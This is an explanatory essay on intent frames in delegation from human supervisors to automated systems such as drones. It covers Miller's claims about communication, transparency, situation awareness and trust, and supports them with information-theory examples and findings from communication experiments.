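# Shared Intent in Delegation to Machines: Effects on Communication, Interpretation, Situation Awareness and Trust

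## What is an intent frame, and what is it said to do?

A supervisor who sends out an automated aircraft often cannot watch it. An enemy may jam the radio link, bad weather may cut it, or the supervisor may be busy with other work, such as a soldier who has to search a building while controlling a small drone. While the aircraft flies unwatched, the supervisor relies mostly on the instructions she gave before it left to know what it is doing. They tell her what it is looking for, roughly which way it should go and what it must avoid.

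An intent frame is the understanding of goal, plan, limits and priorities that a supervisor and a subordinate share once the supervisor has delegated a task. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Its main advocate is Christopher Miller, a researcher at the American company Smart Information Flow Technologies, who also calls it an "intentional frame". He argues that delegating gives both parties expectations, so they need to tell each other less later and can understand the remaining messages more easily. He also expects the supervisor to keep better track of the work and judge better how far to trust the subordinate.

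The subordinate may be a person or a machine, though "understanding" has a more limited meaning for a machine. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning the missions of uncrewed combat aircraft in which the operator's commands and the planning software both refer to one "shared task model". If the operator picks an attack on an airfield, the software automatically adds the flight to the target, because the model lists that flight as part of such an attack. The operator knows this, so she can leave the flight out of her instructions.

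### The terms

Delegation means giving a subordinate a task and some authority to decide how to do it. The supervisor keeps responsibility for the outcome and may require the subordinate to check in before certain steps. But she has to give up some decisions to reduce her workload. Miller writes that the more authority she hands over, the more her workload falls.

When the subordinate is a machine, engineers speak of supervisory control, a concept that goes back to Thomas Sheridan. A computer controls the physical process continuously, while a person divides her attention among displays and sends new instructions from time to time. The timing of her tasks matters for Miller's argument. She plans the work and programs the automation before the machine starts. While it runs, she monitors it, diagnoses problems and intervenes if she must. Much of her learning from what happened comes afterward.

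Situation awareness is knowledge of a changing situation. In a 1995 theory that much of the field uses, Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. For example, a driver sees brake lights, realises there is a queue, and expects to stop.

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) borrowed Endsley's three-level scheme for their SAT model, which sorts what an automated agent should show its operator. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints on them. Level 3 covers predicted results, including how likely the agent is to fail. They define transparency as the quality of an interface that lets the operator understand all this information.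 Endsley's levels build on one another, but an operator does not always need all three SAT levels. Someone short of time may decide well enough from the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the subordinate can and will do, so more trust is not in itself a sign of success. Chen and colleagues say that an operator who learns from a display that the machine is unreliable should trust it less.

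Two more terms describe what people hold in common. A shared mental model is knowledge of the task and the team that is similar enough among members for them to predict one another. Common ground is what the parties to an exchange know, believe or assume together, and know that they share. For example, two pilots who learned the same procedure at different schools could predict each other, but neither will shorten a radio call until she knows that the other learned it too. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, includes goals, progress towards them, roles and awareness of what the system can do under common ground in its *Human Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (2018). An intent frame covers much the same items for a single delegated task.

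### The transparency dilemma

Automation researchers have asked for more transparency since at least the 1990s. Miller wrote in 2018 that experiments had generally supported them, since operators who saw more of what a system was doing and why tended to have better situation awareness and often performed better. But in *Delegation and transparency*, Miller (2014) argues that in most circumstances a person cannot save mental effort by delegating work to automation and still be aware of everything it is doing and why.

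Chen and colleagues partly concede this. They expect workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen, since the operator has to read it. They suggest reducing this effect with well-integrated displays and with software that calculates the chances of success so that she doesn't have to. These measures help, but they don't change when the explanations arrive. Organisations often bring in automation because their people are overloaded, so the explanations arrive when nobody has attention to spare. If a link is jammed, or a spacecraft is so far away that signals lag, they may not arrive at all.

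It was less clear how much transparency adds to operators' workload in practice. Miller complained in 2018 that studies of transparency had seldom looked at workload during overloaded periods, and that those that measured it often relied on coarse questionnaires in which operators rate their own effort. The dilemma was therefore based at first on an argument about limited attention, with few measurements to support it.

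### Miller's answer in 2014 and in 2018

In the 2014 account, delegation determines what needs to be communicated, because the supervisor only has to know how matters stand relative to what she asked for. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, a short symposium paper from the same year, calls this a focusing effect. Delegation sets up expected actions and outcomes, and later messages can confirm them or, more importantly, report deviations from them. His example is an anaesthesiologist in charge of several subordinates. She wants to review their plans at the start and hear occasionally how things are going, and she lets significant deviations interrupt whatever else she is doing. The example shows what such a supervisor prefers, but not whether she follows her patients better this way than with a constant stream of reports.

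In 2018 Miller made the stronger claim that communicating intent itself forms a frame that can increase situation awareness and reduce the communication and mental processing needed later. The 2014 version mostly advises designers on which messages to send, although it already held that delegation makes those messages easier to comprehend. The 2018 version implies that people should need less effort to send and understand the same message when the sender and receiver both know the plan.

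Miller combined this with a proposal he called displaced transparency, in which some information about an agent's goals, reasons and expected behaviour is shared before or after the task, rather than on a screen during it as designers had assumed. He observed that human teams exchange much of this information outside the task. They settle goals, methods and fallback options in training and planning, when there is time to talk, and go over the reasons for their actions in a debriefing. Training may take place years before the action, and a review may take place months after it. Information shared afterwards comes too late to correct the mission just flown, so its value depends on the supervisor and subordinate working together again.

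Miller's proposal reduces communication during a mission but does not eliminate it, because some information cannot be shared in advance. The supervisor can learn the agent's purpose and next step from a plan, and if she knows the time, she can estimate where the aircraft should be. But the plan cannot show her the aircraft's actual position, and Miller grants that without further contact her picture of the situation may be wrong.

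In support of the debriefing half, he could cite Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, who pooled 46 samples with 2,136 people and found that debriefs improved effectiveness by about 25 per cent on average over a control group. This is solid evidence for debriefing but weaker evidence for displaced transparency, because people who debrief also correct mistakes and practise for next time, and the average does not separate those effects from the effect of understanding one another better. Daniel Barber of the AI company SoarTech and his co-authors have taken up the proposal as a design principle, writing guidelines for transparency before, during and after a task, with defence against small drones as their worked example.

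### Four claims that need separate tests

Miller's sentence about the frame packs several effects together, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

A drop in messages is the easiest claimed effect to measure, but it is also the easiest to misread. Entin and Serfaty's 1999 work suggested that high-performing human teams often talk less than poorly integrated ones, but a team may also talk less because its members have lost track of one another. A drop therefore supports the claim for intent frames only if awareness or performance holds up.

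The claim of quicker interpretation is about the messages that are still sent. An experimenter could test it by giving the same report ("turning north") to supervisors who know the plan and to supervisors who don't, and comparing how long they take to work out what it means. Counting messages would not test this, because a team could send as many as before and understand each one faster.

Better situation awareness can mean that the supervisor knows more about the delegated task (what the aircraft is doing, why, and what it will do next) or about everything else she is responsible for. Attending to the aircraft takes attention from the rest of her work, so an intent frame might help her by freeing time for other things, even if she knows no more about the aircraft than before. An experiment that tested only her knowledge of the aircraft would miss that benefit.

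The argument for more accurate trust is different. Miller writes that delegation forms a contract: "perform within the space I have delegated to you and I won't blame you." Declared instructions give the supervisor a standard to judge by. When the result is wrong, she can ask whether the subordinate received the order, whether they both meant the same thing by its terms, or whether the subordinate was incapable of the task. She should learn faster from each episode than someone who never said what she wanted. But trust may not improve along with the other effects, because a supervisor who hears little may conclude that all is well, and the drop in messages would then make her trust less accurate.

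Delegation brings other benefits besides an intent frame. In *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) had already credited flexible delegation with better situation awareness, more accurate use of automation, a more balanced workload and better overall performance. Their argument was about the supervisor's freedom to hand over more or less as needed. If people do better with a delegation interface, the cause may be that freedom or the shared expectations, and a comparison with an ordinary interface cannot separate the two.

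### The four predictions

Miller's 2018 paper closes with four predictions. In plain words:

1. When teammates' mental models of the task match, they need less time, effort and communication to reach the same level of situation awareness.
2. Moving transparency information to before or after the task improves the supervisor's situation awareness and lowers her workload, even when the link is poor or she is busy, provided that the matched models let her make sense of what she learned.
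3. Teammates who sort out differences between their models beforehand draw more accurate conclusions about events, even events that nobody anticipated, with little or no explanation at the time.
4. Teammates who debrief and explain themselves after one mission are more aware of each other's behaviour on the next and predict it better, again even when the situation is new.

Miller had not tested any of these predictions when he wrote, and he said so. The third is the most ambitious, because he predicts that the work of making a plan still helps after events stop following it. None of the predictions concerns trust, so that part of the claim rests on the 2014 argument. The first prediction is about matching models, which teammates can also develop through years of shared training without a supervisor delegating anything. A positive result would therefore leave Miller still needing to show that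 delegating produces the match.

Miller did sketch an experiment in which a person sends a robot to fetch a medical kit in a building with a long corridor and several side rooms. The experimenter can mislead the person about where the kits are, or give the robot's software the wrong location for the person, to create a mismatch and observe its effects. The scenario comes from Talamadupula and colleagues, who reported in 2014 that a robot avoided conflicts over resources 44 to 75 per cent better when its software modelled a human teammate's reasoning. Miller mentions this figure with interest, but it measures the robot's decisions, while his predictions are mostly about what the human knows and how much effort she needs to know it.

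### Framing effects and guessed intent

An intent frame has little in common with the framing effects that psychologists study in judgment. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently between two programmes against a disease depending on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths, even though the facts are the same. A supervisor who agrees a plan with a subordinate, by contrast, learns something new, which gives her a reason to read later messages differently.

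Software that guesses what its user wants comes closer to having an intent frame, but it still lacks one because Miller's frame depends on intent that the supervisor has expressed. For example, a heating system may use the location of the owner's phone to work out when she will be home, and warm the house in time. Even if the guess is excellent, she has stated no goal and has no expectation of what the system will do, so she has nothing to help her interpret its behaviour.

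Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, doubted in the 1980s that machines should rely on recognising intent. In *Plans and Situated Actions* she argued that interaction succeeds because the parties have access to the same situation and can notice and repair differences in understanding. Her argument favours stated intent over guessed intent, but it also poses a problem for Miller, because she held that plans are inherently vague: people make them to cope with circumstances they cannot foresee. Miller accepts this vagueness. A supervisor who tried to close every gap in advance would be writing a program, whereas Miller leaves the gaps to unstated rules and priorities, which he calls a "backplane".

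## Why would a shared plan make messages fewer and quicker to read?

Miller's 2018 paper explains the idea with a reconnaissance flight. A supervisor sends an uncrewed aircraft to look for a target, and she and the aircraft's software use the same plan. The aircraft spends the first hour flying to the search area (ingress) and the second hour searching. After that, it monitors the target if it has found one and flies on (traverses) if it has not.

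Forty-five minutes into the flight, the supervisor has received no messages. From the plan, she can still work out that the aircraft is on its way in, with about a quarter of the leg left, and that it has no target to report because it has not started searching. A colleague who takes over her desk without seeing the plan would have to ask.

At two hours, the aircraft sends one word, "monitoring". The supervisor can conclude that the search is over, that it found a target, and that the aircraft is staying nearby. Her colleague learns only that the aircraft is watching something. At 45 minutes the same word would have puzzled the supervisor, because under the plan the aircraft has nothing to monitor until it has searched.

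Suppose she answers, "Why are you monitoring?" A supervisor with the plan in mind would not need to ask this at two hours, because the aircraft monitors only if it has found a target. Her question is a sign that she and the aircraft are no longer working from the same plan. She may have forgotten that branch, or she may know that someone has already destroyed the target and wonder why the aircraft is still there. A subordinate who recognises the mismatch can resolve it directly instead of describing the target.

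### Counting in bits

We can quantify this effect using Claude Shannon's information theory. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

Suppose the aircraft could be doing any of eight things, and a supervisor without a plan considers them all equally likely. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one, because each answer halves the possibilities, from eight to four to two to one. A bit is the information in one such answer, so her uncertainty comes to 3 bits. The general measure of uncertainty is entropy. For M equally likely possibilities it is log₂ M, as the review article *Information Theory and Cognition* notes. For unequal ones it is

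H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possibility.

Once she has the plan, she puts a probability of 0.93 on the activity scheduled for this time and 0.01 on each of the other seven. Her entropy falls to about 0.56 bits, so the plan removes about four fifths of her uncertainty before the aircraft sends anything.

Surprisal measures the information in a single report as −log₂ p, where p is the probability she gave the reported event beforehand. A report that the aircraft is doing what she expected carries about 0.1 bits. A report of any other activity carries about 6.6 bits, more than twice the 3 bits her colleague without the plan would get from it. Engineers use the same quantity to design codes, assigning short signals to likely messages and long signals to unlikely ones to keep the average signal short.

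Such a code keeps signals short on average only if the probabilities it assumes are close to the true ones. Suppose a storm has upset the schedule and the aircraft is now equally likely to be doing any of the eight things, but both sides still use the code they built for the plan. They now need a long signal seven times out of eight. Their average signal length is the cross-entropy, −Σ q log₂ p, where q is the true probability of each activity and p is the assumed one. This is about 5.8 bits, compared with 3 if they had never made a plan.

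| | Expected report | Any other report | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Events follow the plan | 0.1 bits | 6.6 bits | 0.56 bits |
| Plan is wrong, all eight equally likely | 0.1 bits | 6.6 bits | 5.8 bits |

With these numbers, a pair who always give the scheduled activity a probability of 0.93 gain from the plan only if it holds on more than about 54 per cent of missions. If it holds on half of them, they average 3.2 bits, slightly worse than having no plan. But a pair who knew that the plan failed half the time could lower that probability to about 0.53 and average 2.3 bits. So even an unreliable plan can save communication, as long as the pair don't overestimate its reliability.

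### Reporting by exception

A yes-or-no report sent on its own takes a whole bit, and engineers can average less than one bit per report only by coding many reports together. A subordinate who sends one report at a time can more simply report by exception, which means sending a message only when events depart from the agreed plan. In the example, an aircraft that would otherwise report at every checkpoint reports at about one in fourteen.

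When a message does arrive, the supervisor gains 3.8 of the 6.6 bits before she reads it, because she thought a message only 7 per cent likely. The content supplies the other 2.8 bits by identifying which of seven deviations occurred.

Silence also gives her information, but how much depends on how reliably the subordinate reports deviations and the channel delivers the reports. If both are perfectly reliable, silence raises her confidence that the aircraft is on plan from 93 to 100 per cent. If one deviation report in five fails to get through, silence raises it to about 98.5 per cent. If the link is dead, she would hear nothing whatever the aircraft did, so she should stay at 93 per cent, even though an hour of quiet might make her feel more confident.

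These figures assume that link failures and departures from the plan are independent, but the two are often related. An aircraft that has crashed can't report the crash. Miller also mentions control systems that send an aircraft back to a designated point when it loses the control signal. The broken link then causes the departure from the plan, and a supervisor who doesn't know about the break will think the aircraft is still searching when it is flying back.

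One remedy is a short signal at regular intervals that confirms only that the link works. The anaesthesiologist in Miller's example gets a similar safeguard from her occasional progress reports. A regular signal reverses what silence means, because a supervisor who expects one every ten minutes should worry when it doesn't arrive. So the two sides have to agree on when to report as well as on what to do. If the supervisor thinks they agreed on regular reports and the subordinate thinks they agreed to report only exceptions, a normal flight will alarm the supervisor.

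People rely less on silence in ordinary conversation. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe grounding, the process by which people establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. They argue that speakers want positive evidence of understanding, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a fitting reply. Someone who looked only for signs of misunderstanding would often assume, with little justification, that they had been understood. A supervisor who relies on reports by exception is in that position once the aircraft has left. She can compensate beforehand, for example by having the subordinate repeat the plan and say what it would do if the search found nothing.

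### Does she read the remaining messages faster?

Leaving things out saves the sender effort. For the receiver's saving, the oldest evidence comes from experiments on reaction time.

*Information Theory and Cognition* describes a reaction-time experiment that Merkel ran in 1885. Participants rested their ten fingers on ten keys and lifted the finger that matched the numeral they saw, with Arabic numerals 1 to 5 for the right hand and Roman numerals I to V for the left. In 1952 William Hick analysed Merkel's data along with his own and found that reaction time grew with log(M + 1), where M is the number of possible signals and the added one counts "no signal" as a possibility. Going from one possible signal to three therefore adds as much time as going from three to seven. Ray Hyman then varied how likely each signal was and found that response times followed the information it carried, so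 people answered probable signals faster than improbable ones.

If reports from an aircraft work the same way, a supervisor with a plan will read "monitoring" at two hours faster than a colleague without one, but she will take in a deviation more slowly because it surprises her more. Reporting by exception therefore leaves her with the messages she reads slowest, since the subordinate omits those she would have read fastest. She still saves time overall because she has fewer messages to read, but an experimenter who timed only the messages she received might find no gain in speed, or even a loss. A supervisor can reduce the problem by discussing likely deviations in advance, so that they surprise her less.

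Psychologists have disputed what the reaction-time results mean. Hick thought of the person as a communication channel with limited capacity. Donald Laming answered that this explanation "will not wash", as *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* recounts, because participants see one signal at a time and so have no opportunity for the sophisticated coding that Shannon's theorem requires. His objection does not affect the measured times, but it means a bit count alone cannot explain them. A simpler explanation would be that people prepare for the signals they expect.

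Practice is a bigger problem for applying Hick's law to supervisors. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, some researchers found that the law holds only for unpractised people, and that after enough training the number of choices no longer affects their speed. A supervisor who has read thousands of status reports might react equally fast to all of them. Lifting a finger when a numeral appears is also much simpler than working out what an aircraft is doing and why, so the size of any gain in the first task is a poor guide to the gain in the second.

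### How partners shorten their descriptions

An experiment in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) is closer to real messages. Two students sat with a screen between them, each with the same 12 cards showing abstract figures from the Chinese puzzle game tangram. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs each did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time.

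Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. The number of turns a director took to get a figure placed fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the sixth round he just called it "the ice skater". The pairs misplaced only about 2 per cent of the figures, so they still understood each other with fewer words.

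Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also found that directors needed 4.6 fewer words with each position they filled in the first round, but only 0.4 fewer in the sixth. Having fewer figures left to choose from could explain the first decline, but the choice narrowed in the same way in both rounds, so a simple bit count would wrongly predict equal declines. By the sixth round, the partners were relying on descriptions that both had accepted earlier. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also mention Krauss and Weinheimer's earlier finding that speakers shorten their descriptions only when the listener can talk back. This suggests that a supervisor who sends out a plan and gets no reply may not be able to speak as briefly afterwards as one who talked it through.

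In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (1992), the same two researchers, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, tested how much it matters to have been part of the earlier conversation. They put 96 students in groups of three. In each group, a director did six rounds with one partner and then six with the other. The second partner had spent the first six rounds in one of four places.

| Where the second partner was during the first six rounds | Time for their first round with the director | Director's words per figure |
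|---|---|---|
| Sitting silently beside the director | 70 s | 15 |
| In the next room, watching and listening by video | 128 s | 23 |
| In another room, doing something unrelated | 196 s | 30 |
| In the same room, hearing the talk without seeing the figures | 217 s | 46 |

The people who heard the conversation without seeing the figures did no better than those who had missed it. The difference between the top two rows is more surprising. Those watching by video saw and heard everything that the silent partner at the table did, and the director knew it, yet their first round took almost twice as long. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark attribute this to directors feeling surer of what they shared with someone who had been part of the conversation. This implies that a supervisor who joins the planning may later need fewer words than one who only reads the finished plan, although nobody in the experiment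 was delegating a task.

The experiment gives much stronger evidence that shared knowledge saves effort for the sender than for the receiver. The times are for the pair as a whole, and they correlated at 0.98 with the number of words. Dividing the time of each second partner's first round by the director's word count gives about 0.4 to 0.5 seconds per word in all four groups, with no consistent advantage for those who shared more. This measure is rough because it ignores the matcher's words and the time spent moving cards. But it suggests that well-acquainted partners finished sooner because they had less to say, and it gives no sign that they understood each word faster.

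Clark and Brennan help explain why it could be worth doing this talking early. They hold that people try to minimise their joint effort, meaning the work both of them do from the start of a contribution until both accept it. Every extra turn adds to this effort, by an amount that depends on the medium. Across a table, a puzzled look is enough to prompt a correction, but over a link with a long delay the same correction takes a message, a wait and a reply. A supervisor who goes over the plan in person therefore clears up most misunderstandings where doing so takes little effort.

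### When a report does not fit

In their data/frame account of sensemaking, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues describe what the receiver does with a message. A few early cues bring to mind a frame, such as a story, a map or a plan. The frame guides what the receiver looks for and what she counts as relevant data. When new data fit, she adds them to the frame and moves on. When they don't, she may question the frame, explain the data away, or look for a frame that fits better.

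On Klein's account, "monitoring" is easy to read at two hours because the supervisor already expects it. At 45 minutes, she has to decide whether the aircraft came across a target on the way in or the software reported the wrong state before she can use the message. The account describes the kinds of work she does but gives no times, so it makes Miller's claim about effort plausible without measuring it. It also allows for a worse outcome, in which people explain away a report that should have changed their minds, which is how some accidents began.

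The subordinate can help by choosing what to explain. In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot should keep a model of its human teammate's goals, knowledge and workload, including what she expects of the robot. They write that a shared mental state can reduce the need for explicit communication, but that teammates do not have to share every piece of information. In their hypothetical search-and-rescue scenario, a robot borrows equipment from another team's robot but doesn't tell its human partner, because it knows she is busy.

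In 2017, the same research group also proposed model reconciliation, a way for a robot to explain a plan that looks wrong to a person. The robot compares its own model of the task with its estimate of the person's model. It then searches for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make the plan look right to them, and explains only those. Suppose the supervisor asks "Why are you monitoring?" If she has forgotten what the aircraft should do after a successful search, it can remind her of that rule. If she remembers the rule but missed that the aircraft found a target, it can tell her that. In either case, it does not have to explain the whole mission.

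This method connects planning with short explanations, because the more the two models agree, the fewer corrections are needed. But the aircraft can only estimate what she believes. Chakraborti and colleagues say robots have to infer or learn such models from observation, and that these models are often very incomplete and uncertain, especially when the teammates are human. If the aircraft wrongly assumes that she remembers the rule, it will leave out the sentence she needs.

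### Does the planning pay for itself?

Planning takes time, which the supervisor recovers only if the plan saves at least as much time later. The online essay *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination* compares this to buying a machine, because everyone in the group has to put in effort at the start and the benefits arrive over a long period of use. The essay is about the questions and assumptions that engineers or scientists agree on, which are broader than a flight plan, but the same trade-off applies to a briefing.

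In another invented example, a briefing takes the supervisor ten minutes, or 600 seconds, and saves her 20 seconds on each later report. She recovers this time after 30 reports. Now suppose that 7 reports in 100 depart from the plan, and that each of these takes her 20 seconds longer than it would have without the briefing. Her average saving drops to 17.2 seconds, so she needs 35 reports. If the plan is as wrong as it was after the storm, only one report in eight fits it, and she loses an average of 15 seconds per report. She would then have been better off without the briefing, however long the mission lasts.

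Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark did not design their 1992 experiment to test whether listening first saves time overall, but their measured times allow the calculation. The partners who sat beside the director spent an average of 939 seconds listening to the first six rounds. Their own six rounds then took 265 seconds in total, compared with 530 for the partners who had been away, so 939 seconds of listening saved 265 seconds. More rounds would hardly have increased the saving, because by the sixth round the two groups were almost equally fast (38 and 40 seconds).

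Listening in took three and a half seconds for every second it saved in the later rounds, so it was worthwhile only if the supervisor valued the later time at least that much more. She may well do so, since she plans when she is free and reads reports when she has several other things to watch. Miller describes a similar tradeoff: negotiating or reviewing a plan takes longer than ordering one, but gives the supervisor a better understanding of what the subordinate will do. She can also reuse the plan on later missions, which spreads the initial time across them.

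## What must the supervisor state, and what can stay unsaid?

A briefing takes time, so a supervisor must choose what to include. She can say what she wants, how to get it, what to avoid or what matters most. Each choice leaves different questions unanswered once the subordinate has left.

### Five ways to delegate

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller lists five methods a supervisor can use alone or together: stating a goal, giving a full or partial plan, ruling things out (negative constraints), requiring things (positive stipulations) and setting priorities. Suppose a mountain-rescue supervisor sends a drone to search a valley for a missing hiker.

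| Method | Instruction | Message it makes unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Find out whether the hiker is in the valley." | The drone's request for approval each time it changes route |
| Plan | "Fly up the east slope and back down the west." | The drone's announcement of where it will go next |
| Negative constraint | "Stay out of the northern gorge." | Her question whether it is about to enter the gorge |
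| Positive stipulation | "Photograph the hut by the lake." | Her later order to check the hut |
| Priorities | "Covering the whole valley matters more than sharp pictures." | The drone's question whether to fly higher and faster as daylight runs out |

A drone given only a goal has the most freedom, but its supervisor knows least about where it is. Under Miller's rules, a subordinate with a goal may use any available means, while one with a plan should follow it whatever the outcome. With a plan, the supervisor knows where to look for the drone, but the plan may keep it from succeeding. If the drone's camera picks up a rucksack at the mouth of a side valley, for example, the plan alone gives it no reason to leave its route. If the supervisor states both the goal and the plan, the flight is predictable and the drone can recognise when the plan no longer serves the goal.

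Miller also requires the subordinate to report if it can't achieve the goal, follow the plan, respect the constraint or meet the stipulation. This duty allows reporting by exception. Miller doesn't require such reports for priorities, presumably because a subordinate can serve them better or worse but can't clearly fail. So a supervisor who gave only priorities would learn little from an hour of silence. She could fix this by adding a threshold, such as "tell me if you can't cover half the valley".

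Priorities are most useful when the supervisor can't foresee what will happen. Miller's prototype used them to allocate capacity on a military communications network. A commander could give any request for weather information a value of 0.2, but raise it to 0.8 if the information was for a reconnaissance task and was requested from a particular satellite. The software applied the most specific rule that fitted each request. If one commander valued a request at 0.7 and her superior valued it at 0.5, the software could average the two.

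There is some evidence that people also work well from stated priorities. Holder (2017), in *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, describes an experiment by Winner and colleagues that compared military orders naming a specific course of action with orders listing priorities, such as how to weigh risk and cost. The orders listing priorities led to closer agreement about what the commander meant and to better adaptation.

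### Calling a play

A supervisor who often delegates the same kind of task can agree in advance on a "play", a named template that fixes a goal and a range of acceptable methods. Miller takes the idea from American football, where a "Hail Mary" sends many players as far down the field as they can run while the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players can vary how they run, dodge and block, and the quarterback can throw to any of them. But if he runs with the ball instead, it isn't a Hail Mary, even if he gains as much ground.

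Miller and his colleagues built software called Playbook on this idea. Each label represents a hierarchical task network, a tree that breaks the task into subtasks and shows their order, which ones are optional and which are alternatives. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a "Ground Attack" by uncrewed aircraft. It must include a flight in, an attack and a flight out, and it may include suppression of the enemy's air defences, using artillery support, a decoy or a second attack. The flight in must begin with a take-off, but assembling in the air is optional.

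Miller and colleagues compare this tree to what pilots know when a commander opens a briefing with "Today we're going to fly a Ground Attack mission". The pilots know roughly what they will be doing, what she still has to tell them and which decisions they will make themselves. Software with the same tree can determine that it needs a target from her but that it may choose the route itself.

The supervisor therefore has to state the details that change from one use to the next, since the label covers the rest. In the airfield-attack prototype, the operator had to supply a target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point, and could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. In the hiker example, a "valley search" play could include the flight out, the sweep and the return, but the supervisor would still have to name the valley.

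Designers must also decide how finely to divide the tasks. Miller and colleagues distinguish the lowest level at which a person would want to give orders from the lowest level at which the software has to reason. A supervisor may need to say only "move to this position", while the software must work out speeds and angles of flight. Messages about those details would distract her.

The supervisor can also tune a play when calling it. A quarterback can tell four players exactly which patterns to run. He can also use the play as a starting point for a new one, for example by calling a Hail Mary but planning to fake the pass and run. Tuning takes extra time but makes the result easier to predict, as negotiating a plan does.

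We can measure what she gains in bits, as in the previous section. Suppose the valley search allows four flight patterns, each starting from either end, and all eight combinations are equally likely. She then has 3 bits of uncertainty about what the drone will do. "Start at the lake" reduces this to 2 bits, and naming the pattern removes the rest. But she has to send each of those bits herself, so tuning mostly moves communication from the flight to the briefing. The label saves communication overall, because both sides learned its meaning once and can use it on every search. It makes sense for her to tune only the choices that will matter to her during the flight. If she doesn't care where the drone starts, she can leave that unsaid.

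### How much authority comes with the task?

"Search the valley" doesn't tell the drone whether it may start at once or must first show her its route. The supervisor has to settle this separately, because it determines which messages she should expect. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, distinguishes seven degrees of authority:

- **Full:** the subordinate decides and acts, and need not report.
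- **Inform:** it decides and acts, but tells the supervisor what it did.
- **Override:** it goes ahead unless she steps in.
- **Approval:** it makes a plan and waits for her consent.
- **Recommend:** it proposes a plan, and she decides which plan to use and who will carry it out.
- **Monitor:** she plans and acts, and it offers criticism.
- **None:** she delegates nothing.

The supervisor can give different degrees of authority for different parts of a task. In Miller's example of a flight to photograph a target, the software might need approval to get an aircraft airborne, have full authority over the route and only recommend how to take the picture. In the valley, the supervisor might let the drone choose its own path but require it to ask before flying low over people. Without such an agreement, silence is ambiguous, because a drone may send nothing whether it is waiting for approval or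 searching with full authority.

Early versions of Playbook offered little of this choice. The software was generally free to make any plan within the operator's constraints, and then submitted it for approval before or while carrying it out. Miller proposed letting the operator vary the software's authority too. He presented this as a design, separate from experiments on how people perform with play-calling interfaces.

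### The backplane

Miller also describes two ways of asking an assistant to arrange a trip. "Get me to LAX on Monday" is enough for an assistant who can handle the rest. A less autonomous one must also be told which booking site to use, that a non-stop flight would be good, and that the trip requires a car and a hotel. The short request works only if the assistant already knows these details. This unstated knowledge is part of what Miller calls the backplane.

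In Miller's football example, a captain doesn't need to tell his team not to shoot the opposing players, even though shooting them might be an effective way to complete a Hail Mary. Miller observes that football rule books generally don't mention guns either. The players already know that the conventions of the game and of the society around it rule out shooting anyone.

A captain who could assume none of this would have to write the equivalent of a program, listing every forbidden act, every contingency and every way the play might fail, so delegating would save him very little work.

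The backplane also helps when a play breaks down. A quarterback who can't get the pass away may run with the ball instead. Nobody told him to, and the play is no longer a Hail Mary, but he knows his team wants to gain ground. Unstated priorities can also lead a subordinate to question an order. Military commanders sometimes send a subordinate on a mission it will not survive, but Miller would usually want the subordinate to check that the commander meant to give that order.

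Machines have much less of this background knowledge, though designers have given them some. Oil refineries and nuclear plants have fail-safe behaviours that limit what any command can do. The drone control systems to which Miller's group added play-calling had an automatic return after a lost signal and an alert at "bingo" fuel. At that level, a pilot has just enough fuel left to get home safely. Miller wants planning software to use such limits before take-off too, and warn the supervisor if a play would bring the aircraft down to bingo fuel.

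A built-in default saves the supervisor an instruction, but it becomes part of the understanding she shares with the machine only if she knows about it. If she doesn't know that the drone flies to a designated point when the link fails, she may send a rescue team up the valley to look for it. Miller admits that in any moderately complex system, stated instructions and unstated rules will sometimes combine in surprising ways. How much she can safely leave out therefore depends on the subordinate as much as on the task, since an order that is complete for a colleague of ten years may be dangerously incomplete for a new machine.

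### Does intent mean more than the goal?

Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, who studied military command for Canada's defence research agency, divide intent in a similar way. Explicit intent is what a commander makes public in orders, briefings and answers to questions. Implicit intent is the expectations she leaves unstated, which come from her own habits, military training and the wider culture. A team must share some of both to act together. Implicit intent includes both general rules, such as "don't shoot the other team", and the preferences of a particular commander. For example, an officer may know from experience that his commander would rather arrive late than lose a vehicle.

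Pigeau and McCann define intent as an aim together with everything it connotes. Researchers who build software to recognise people's activities often use the word for the goal alone. US Army doctrine uses a definition between these two. Holder explains that a "commander's intent" is a short written statement of the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that define success. It should leave the method open so that subordinates can find another way if the original plan fails.

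The psychologist Gary Klein asks for more. His list of what a statement of intent should contain has seven items:

1. The purpose of the task, meaning the higher goal it serves.
2. The objective, as a picture of the desired result.
3. The steps of the plan.
4. The reasons for the plan.
5. The key decisions that may come up.
6. The outcomes to avoid.
7. Any other constraints.

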